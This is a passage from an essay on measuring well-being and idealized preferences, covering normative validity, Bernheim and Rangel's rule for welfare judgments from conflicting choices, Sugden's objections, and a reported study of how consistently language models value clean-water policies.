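Alexandrova and Haybron think this approach is reasonable in principle, and compare it to how physicists developed concepts alongside instruments such as thermometers. But they call the practice "theory avoidant", because researchers rely on statistical tests that are too easy to pass. Almost everything people care about correlates with almost everything else. People can also use common sense to explain nearly any pattern, whether well-being rises with income ("money buys happiness") or doesn't ("money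 can't buy happiness").

As a result, two measures can both pass but lead to different advice. In a large international survey, people's evaluations of their lives were more closely related to income and other material prosperity, while their reports of how they felt were more closely related to being treated with respect, having friends to count on and learning new things. Some researchers have preferred life evaluations because they respond more to circumstances such as income and good government. Alexandrova and Haybron ask why responding more to these circumstances has to make a measure better. If hedonism is true, and well-being consists in pleasure, these circumstances may matter less to well-being than policymakers expected.

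Their other example is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a list of 20 words for moods. Its designers used statistics to shorten a long list of English words. They kept "attentive" and "alert" but dropped joy, sadness and serenity. Even if the shorter list summarizes the longer one well, that is a poor reason to think being alert matters more to a good life than being happy.

Alexandrova and Haybron therefore propose a fourth condition, normative validity, which requires a measure to reflect what is important about the thing it measures. At the very least, they think it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being gives any importance to what it measures. This would be a good rule for testers too, and it would exclude verdicts people give when they are tired and drunk. But it would not settle the choice between P1 and P2, since each matters on some serious theory.

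Better instruments might not resolve disagreement among proxies. *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* notes that measures often diverge even when researchers use them for the same thing, such as life satisfaction. Improved methods will probably remove some of these differences, but others are likely to remain because researchers disagree about what they are measuring. For example, they disagree about whether subjective well-being consists only of feelings or also includes people's attitudes toward those feelings.

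Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, ask whether agreement among measures should persuade someone who doubts that well-being can be measured. They accept that agreement often increases confidence, as when independent eyewitnesses tell the same story. But they argue that favorable correlations are no reason to believe the theory behind the measures if researchers would have kept it whatever the correlations turned out to be.

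They give the example of a theory that university students do well by developing their abilities. A questionnaire based on this theory asks students how much they have discovered about themselves. Suppose the theory predicts that students with high scores will be less prone to depression, but they turn out not to be, and a rival questionnaire about pleasant and unpleasant feelings fits the other evidence better. A researcher who follows the usual logic of validation would then have some reason to switch to the rival theory.

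Many moral philosophers would refuse to switch. They think survey data can't answer the question of what makes a life go well, which they would settle by argument and thought experiments. Lange and Grünbaum call this position methodological non-naturalism and conclude that its supporters have no reason to be reassured by agreement among measures, because they don't accept that a theory of well-being should be open to revision on such evidence. One could reply that sciences progress by revising theories and instruments together. Lange and Grünbaum think this begs the question, since a non-naturalist can say that this method works for temperature but not for value.

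The same disagreement can arise over idealized preferences. Suppose the employer finds that P2 matches friends' verdicts, colleagues' verdicts and people's later satisfaction much better than P1 does. If her theory about calm, briefed verdicts was an empirical hypothesis about which verdicts fit best with everything else, she should now reconsider it. A philosopher who believes on other grounds that only calm, briefed verdicts have authority will say that P2's predictions and the friends' and colleagues' verdicts are in agreement about something other than idealized preferences.

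Non-naturalists are probably right that correlations alone can't establish what matters. But they can't ignore evidence entirely, because even a theory reached by pure argument can depend on assumptions about people, such as that the order in which they hear the facts makes no difference.

### Language models and questions without answers

In October 2026, Alexander and Kling applied this approach to language models in *Validity Without Ground Truth*. Economists have long used surveys to estimate what people would pay for things that nobody sells, such as clean rivers. There is no market price to compare the answers with, so they check whether the answers follow sensible patterns. Alexander and Kling gave one of these surveys to six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model had to advise a household of four on whether to vote for a policy that would improve water quality and impose an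 annual tax for five years.

There were nine policies, ten levels of tax from $20 to $3,000 a year, and three household incomes. Each model answered every combination ten times, for a total of 16,200 votes. Economic theory makes several predictions about sensible answers:

- Support should fall as the tax rises.
- A policy that includes everything another one does, and more, should be worth at least as much.
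- Cleaner water near home should be worth more than the same improvement elsewhere.
- Households with higher incomes should be willing to pay more.

The older and smaller models did poorly on the first prediction. For a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting "yes" in all 600 of its first-round answers, including at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still recommended "yes" 87% of the time at that price. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, responded to price when the watershed was distant but hardly at all when it was the household's own. In five of eight comparisons, they also valued improving a whole region less than improving only the local watershed inside it.

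The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every one of these tests that Alexander and Kling could score. But their valuations were far higher than those of the people who had taken the original survey. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's averaged about four times the human figures and Terra's about six times. For a modest improvement in the local watershed, the estimates were:

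| | Willingness to pay per year |
|---|---|
| People in the original survey | $316 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 |

The models' valuations also rose much faster with income than people's usually do.

Alexander and Kling write that "Consistency is not accuracy." A model could pass all the tests by following a simple rule, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance. If that share were four times too high, the model would still rank the policies correctly. The human figures don't establish the true value either, since they come from what people said they would pay. The gap shows that the models and the respondents can't all be right about what the policy is worth to a typical household, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

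A tester could run similar checks on a model that predicts idealized preferences. If the model predicts that Ines, when calm and briefed, would accept a job at 4,000 euros a month, it should not predict that she would refuse the same job at 4,500. A model that fails this test is probably unreliable whichever idealizing conditions are right, so the test is worth running before choosing a proxy. A model that passes might still exaggerate how much a higher salary matters to her.

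A second model's agreement is weaker support for a prediction than it seems, because both models may have learned from much of the same text, possibly including economists' papers on how sensible respondents answer such surveys. Sonnet 5 and Terra come from different companies, and both would recommend paying $1,000 a year for the modest local improvement, about three times what people in the survey thought it was worth. If the two models had reached that conclusion independently, their agreement might persuade a household that it had undervalued clean water.

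## Reporting results condition by condition

All the replies so far depend on finding the right conditions, or evidence about the verdict people would give under them. A tester could instead publish how well a predictor does under each of several conditions and let users decide which one matters. Or the tester could rely only on verdicts that people give under every acceptable condition, so that nobody has to choose a condition.

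### A score for each proxy

The employer who sent 100 people abroad could publish both scores for each predictor, since these are prediction claims she has tested. If she makes no authority claim, she doesn't have to decide whether calm, briefed verdicts (P1) count for more than verdicts after a year abroad (P2). Readers can use predictor A if they trust calm reflection, or B if they trust experience.

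Car makers similarly publish separate fuel economy figures for city and highway driving. Drivers know roughly how much of each they do, but Ines may not know whether calm or experience should count for more.

Some users will have theories that combine the two proxies, as two of the employer's own earlier attempts did:

| Verdict that counts | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and briefed | 86 | 63 |
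| After a year abroad | 61 | 84 |
| Whichever of these each person said they would trust more | 75 | 72 |
| After a year abroad if the person learned something there, otherwise calm and briefed | 70 | 77 |

Nobody could calculate the last two rows from the first two, because the last two depend on which people each predictor got right. The employer should therefore publish every prediction next to that person's two verdicts, with the names removed. Users could then score the predictors by any theory that draws on these verdicts.

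A and B also no longer compete if each is used to predict something different. An adviser could use A to forecast what Ines would decide when calm and briefed, and B to forecast what she would think after a year in Oslo. In the trial, both forecasts were right for at least 70 people (86 + 84 − 100). Ines might usefully learn that she would probably refuse now but be glad of the job later. But if she then asks the adviser what to do, the adviser has to weigh one forecast against the other, which brings back the authority claim.

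Even the published table is not completely neutral, because the employer had to decide which conditions to include.

### Verdicts that every acceptable condition supports

Economists have a similar problem. They traditionally judge what is better for people by what they choose, but people's choices can depend on the time of day or on which option is the default. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to draw conclusions from choices that conflict. They describe a choice situation as a set of options together with circumstances that may affect the choice but are not part of what the person gets. An evaluator first decides which situations to admit as relevant to welfare, and then applies this rule:

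*x* is unambiguously better than *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, in any admitted situation.

Suppose a hospital in Porto also offers Ines a job. A tester finds out how she would rank her three options under three conditions, and she always picks the highest-ranked option available.

| Condition | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and briefed | Lisbon | Oslo | Porto |
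| After a trial month in Oslo | Oslo | Lisbon | Porto |
| After a month with her parents | Lisbon | Porto | Oslo |

How much the tester can conclude depends on how many of these conditions the tester admits:

| Conditions admitted | Unambiguous comparisons |
|---|---|
| Calm and briefed | Lisbon over Oslo, Lisbon over Porto, Oslo over Porto |
| The above and the month in Oslo | Lisbon over Porto, Oslo over Porto |
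| All three | Lisbon over Porto |

Adding a condition can remove comparisons but never add any, because it gives Ines another chance to choose the supposedly worse option. The one comparison left is still useful because it rules out taking the Porto job while she can stay in Lisbon. It would disappear too if the tester included the verdict she gives after a quarrel with her boss, when she would take any job over her present one.

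The comparisons can't run in a circle as long as the tester admits a situation in which Ines is offered Lisbon, Porto and Oslo together and chooses one. If Lisbon were better than Porto, Porto better than Oslo, and Oslo better than Lisbon, she could not choose any of the three.

Bernheim's later paper, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), shows that no other ranking meets a few modest requirements. The ranking must contain no circles. It must place *x* above *y* whenever the person never chooses *y* with *x* available, so it has to include every unambiguous comparison. It also must not place any available option above one the person chose in an admitted situation, which prevents anyone from adding further comparisons. If Ines sometimes chooses Lisbon when she could have Oslo, a ranking that put Oslo above Lisbon would contradict that choice.

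When a tester treats proxies as witnesses, their agreement is weaker evidence if they share a source, but under Bernheim and Rangel's rule it doesn't matter why the verdicts agree. If Ines would refuse Porto under all three conditions, people who disagree about which condition has authority can all accept that she should refuse it. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* similarly aims for an "incompletely theorized agreement", a principle that people can accept while disagreeing about more fundamental questions.

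This makes the rule especially suitable for the constituting view, on which there is no hidden fact behind the verdicts. On the tracking view, Ines could be wrong about Porto under all three conditions, and the rule does not prevent that.

### The 65 undisputed cases

The rule gives a verdict for the 65 of the employer's 100 people whose answers were the same before and after the year abroad. A and B each predicted 56 of these correctly, or about 86%. Because they tie on these 65 and the rule gives no verdict for the other 35, it can't show which predictor is better.

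A tester who reports the 86% should also report that it covers only 65 people. Otherwise, adding conditions could make a predictor look better just by removing the difficult cases. Suppose a third proxy left only 40 people whose answers never changed, and A was right about 38 of them. A's accuracy would rise to 95% without any improvement in its predictions. It is more informative to report that A was right about 56 people and wrong about 9, and that 35 had no agreed verdict.

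Ines, like other new applicants, has not spent a year in Oslo, so nobody knows whether her two verdicts would agree. A and B can help, because they tend to make opposite predictions when a person's verdicts conflict. Among the 35 disputed people, A matched P1 for 30 and B matched P2 for 28, so they made opposite predictions for at least 23 (30 + 28 − 35). Among the 65 undisputed people, each made 9 mistakes, so they made opposite predictions for at most 18.

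The person's verdicts conflicted at least 56% of the time (23 out of 41) when A and B disagreed, and at most about 20% of the time (12 out of 59) when A and B agreed. If Ines resembles the people in the trial and the predictors disagree about her, she probably has no verdict that both conditions support.

### Deciding which conditions to admit

Applying the rule requires a list of admitted conditions, and drawing up the list requires a theory, though it can be weaker than the ones considered so far. To use P1 alone, the employer has to claim that a calm, briefed verdict counts even when experience contradicts it. If she admits both P1 and P2, she only has to claim that no other condition should overturn a verdict reached under both.

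It is also worse for her to leave out a condition that should count than to include one that should not. If she leaves one out, she may endorse a comparison that it would have overturned. Including one that should not count loses her some comparisons, but every condition that should count still supports those that remain. This is a reason to include doubtful conditions, although if she includes too many she will have nothing left to report.

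Bernheim's own test for excluding choices is meant to avoid a circle much like the one that critics of proxies describe. Economists often define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with someone's true preferences, and then infer the true preferences from choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim instead calls a choice a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. His example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left and step into traffic coming from the right. Ines's refusal based on a false belief about rent would also be a mistake if she would accept once she learned the real figure.

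The economist Robert Sugden has criticized this kind of correction for years. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argued that economists who correct people's choices assume an inner rational agent, whose consistent preferences would emerge if psychology did not interfere. They found no psychological basis for such an agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* reports that the critique did not persuade defenders of these corrections, but that nobody had yet given an equally full alternative account of what the corrections assume.

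In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden called Bernheim and Rangel's way of handling conflicting choices "rather unhelpful". He later withdrew the remark as unfair in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, and accepted that narrowing the possible judgments by agreement does not require an inner rational agent. He still objected to the earlier step, in which the evaluator decides that some choices don't count.

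Sugden takes an example from Bernheim's work on financial education. One investment of $10 grows by 6% a day for 15 days, and another pays $24 after 15 days. The two are identical apart from rounding, but someone who doesn't understand compound interest may value them differently. Bernheim and his coauthors would exclude the valuation of the first investment and keep the other. Sugden objects that a rate of return and a final amount are like two languages for describing the same payments, and neither is more correct. In his view, the researchers observe that people don't know some mathematics that economists happen to use, and infer from this that those people make mistakes in everyday decisions.

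*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) suggests a way to check which description people need. If people offered 6% a day would pay to learn the final amount, but people told the final amount would pay nothing to learn the rate, that would be good evidence that they care about the final amount. This evidence would not depend on the researcher's opinion of how people ought to think about money. Bernheim seems to have the better argument on this example.

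Sugden's more general doubt, which is harder to answer, is that people's sense of what matters in life may depend on context as much as their choices do. Thoma (2020) defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach by appealing to the preferences someone would reach through ideal, well-informed reasoning from their current interests. Sugden replies that those interests may also change with context, in which case the reasoning has no fixed starting point.

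People's choices can vary with the conditions even when they don't obviously misunderstand their options. In a study that Infante and colleagues describe, office workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than just after lunch. They all knew what apples and Mars bars were like, so Bernheim's test gives no clear reason to exclude either choice.

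Bernheim's test therefore works best for false beliefs and gives much less guidance about calm, homesickness or family pressure. It might even admit the verdict of a sect recruit who fully understands what life in the sect is like. The employer wanted to exclude such verdicts but keep Pavel's homesick refusal after his year abroad. She needs more theory than the test provides to do both.

Asking people which of their choices should count doesn't remove the need for this theory. Suppose someone plans on Monday to save their bonus but wants to spend it when it arrives on Tuesday. If they decide on Monday which of these choices to respect, they are again deciding in advance. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is another choice situation. Counting it as evidence can't settle the conflict unless the evaluator lets it exclude other choices, which needs its own justification.

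### How much the remaining comparisons can settle

An incomplete ranking can still support precise advice, especially when the options involve money. In one of Bernheim's examples, a man has two football tickets, and the lowest price he would accept for them varies from $50 to $60 depending on how someone presents the decision. An evaluator can conclude that using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him without deciding which presentation is best.

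The Oslo hospital can use the same method to work out how much to offer Ines. Suppose she would need an extra 300 euros a month to prefer Oslo to Lisbon when calm and briefed, and an extra 1,100 after a month with her parents. After a month in Oslo, she would accept even if the hospital cut its offer by up to 400. A raise of more than 1,100 euros would then make Oslo unambiguously better than Lisbon, and a cut of more than 400 would make it unambiguously worse. At the current salary, there is no verdict. If the tester had a good reason to exclude the month with her parents, a raise of just over 300 would be enough to make Oslo unambiguously better.

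Such ranges can be wide. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while others, choosing between a mug and money, typically valued it at $3.12. If both ways of asking are acceptable, giving a typical student a mug is worthwhile at a cost of $2 and wasteful at $8, but the rule gives no answer at $5.

Large disagreements about conditions sometimes make little difference to a decision. Bernheim describes his study with Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov of 401(k) plans, which are American workplace pensions. Employees contribute at a default rate unless they choose another, and so many keep the default that switching seems to be extremely burdensome for them. Under other conditions, they might behave as if it were almost no burden. The choice of the best default depends little on which conditions are used,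 because only employees who switch bear the burden, and they tend to be those for whom it is small.

Suppose 80 of 100 employees keep the default and behave as if switching would cost them $2,000 each, while the other 20 switch and behave as if it cost them $50 each. The average apparent cost is $1,610, but the 20 switches cost only $1,000 in total, or $10 per employee. An evaluator who counts that cost in full will therefore differ from one who ignores it by only $10 per employee.

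Bernheim acknowledges that the rule may settle very little when people's choices vary widely. He thinks it is honest to admit this, and that anyone who wants a sharper answer should look for better evidence about which choices to exclude. That advice is reasonable when the missing evidence is about misunderstandings. But the employer could not use more evidence of that kind to decide whether attachments formed abroad should count as much as those formed at home.

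People may also most need advice in the cases without an agreed verdict. Suppose 28 of the 35 people with conflicting verdicts consult an adviser, but only 13 of the 65 others do. About two thirds of the adviser's clients would then have no agreed verdict, compared with 35% of the whole group. For example, a palliative care patient whose will to live is usually strong might ask to stop treatment on a bad night. The calm and distressed verdicts would then conflict just when staff have to act.

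One of the options can still happen even if the tester declines to rank them. If the staff wait, treatment continues, which is the same result as following the calm verdict. If Ines waits, the hospital will hire someone else, which has the same result as a refusal. A tester who leaves disputed cases open should therefore say what will happen if nobody decides.

Sometimes we can avoid the choice. Sugden thinks economists should pay more attention to people's opportunities than to their welfare. He points out that a 30-year-old can reasonably want a larger pension without knowing what will matter to them at 70. Similarly, if the Lisbon hospital agreed to keep Ines's job open for a year, she could go to Oslo without deciding whether her present verdict or her later one should count. But a patient who stops treatment may not be able to reverse that decision.

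### Convergence and indeterminacy

Carlsmith doubts that anyone can single out one correct idealization, so he considers two ways of working with several. The more hopeful one relies on the idealizations converging. The order in which someone reads, reflects and gains experience may make little difference, as long as they avoid obvious missteps. If so, people could disagree about procedures and still agree about what to do. The employer's trial supports this hope for 65 people but not for the other 35.

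The other possibility is to tolerate some indeterminacy. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a bald person may have. Carlsmith expects that his possible idealized selves would disagree about a lot, but that few of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. He also notes that people who can't agree on a voting procedure may still all reject one that would make everyone lose horribly. Similarly, Bernheim and Rangel's rule rules out Porto for Ines without choosing between Oslo and Lisbon.

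Lukas Gloor, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, objected that betting on convergence is safe only for people who have not yet formed firm values. The argument for always making that bet is that if different ways of reflecting lead to the same place, people who ignore it miss something important, and if they don't, no outcome is better than another. But if Ines is already certain that she wants to be near her parents, and only some ways of reflecting would weaken that commitment, she could lose something she cares about by following one of those.

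Carlsmith goes further and denies that even complete convergence would oblige anyone to accept the result. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that produced it. On this view, Ines could learn that she would choose Lisbon over Porto under every condition on the tester's list and still ask whether the list was a good one.
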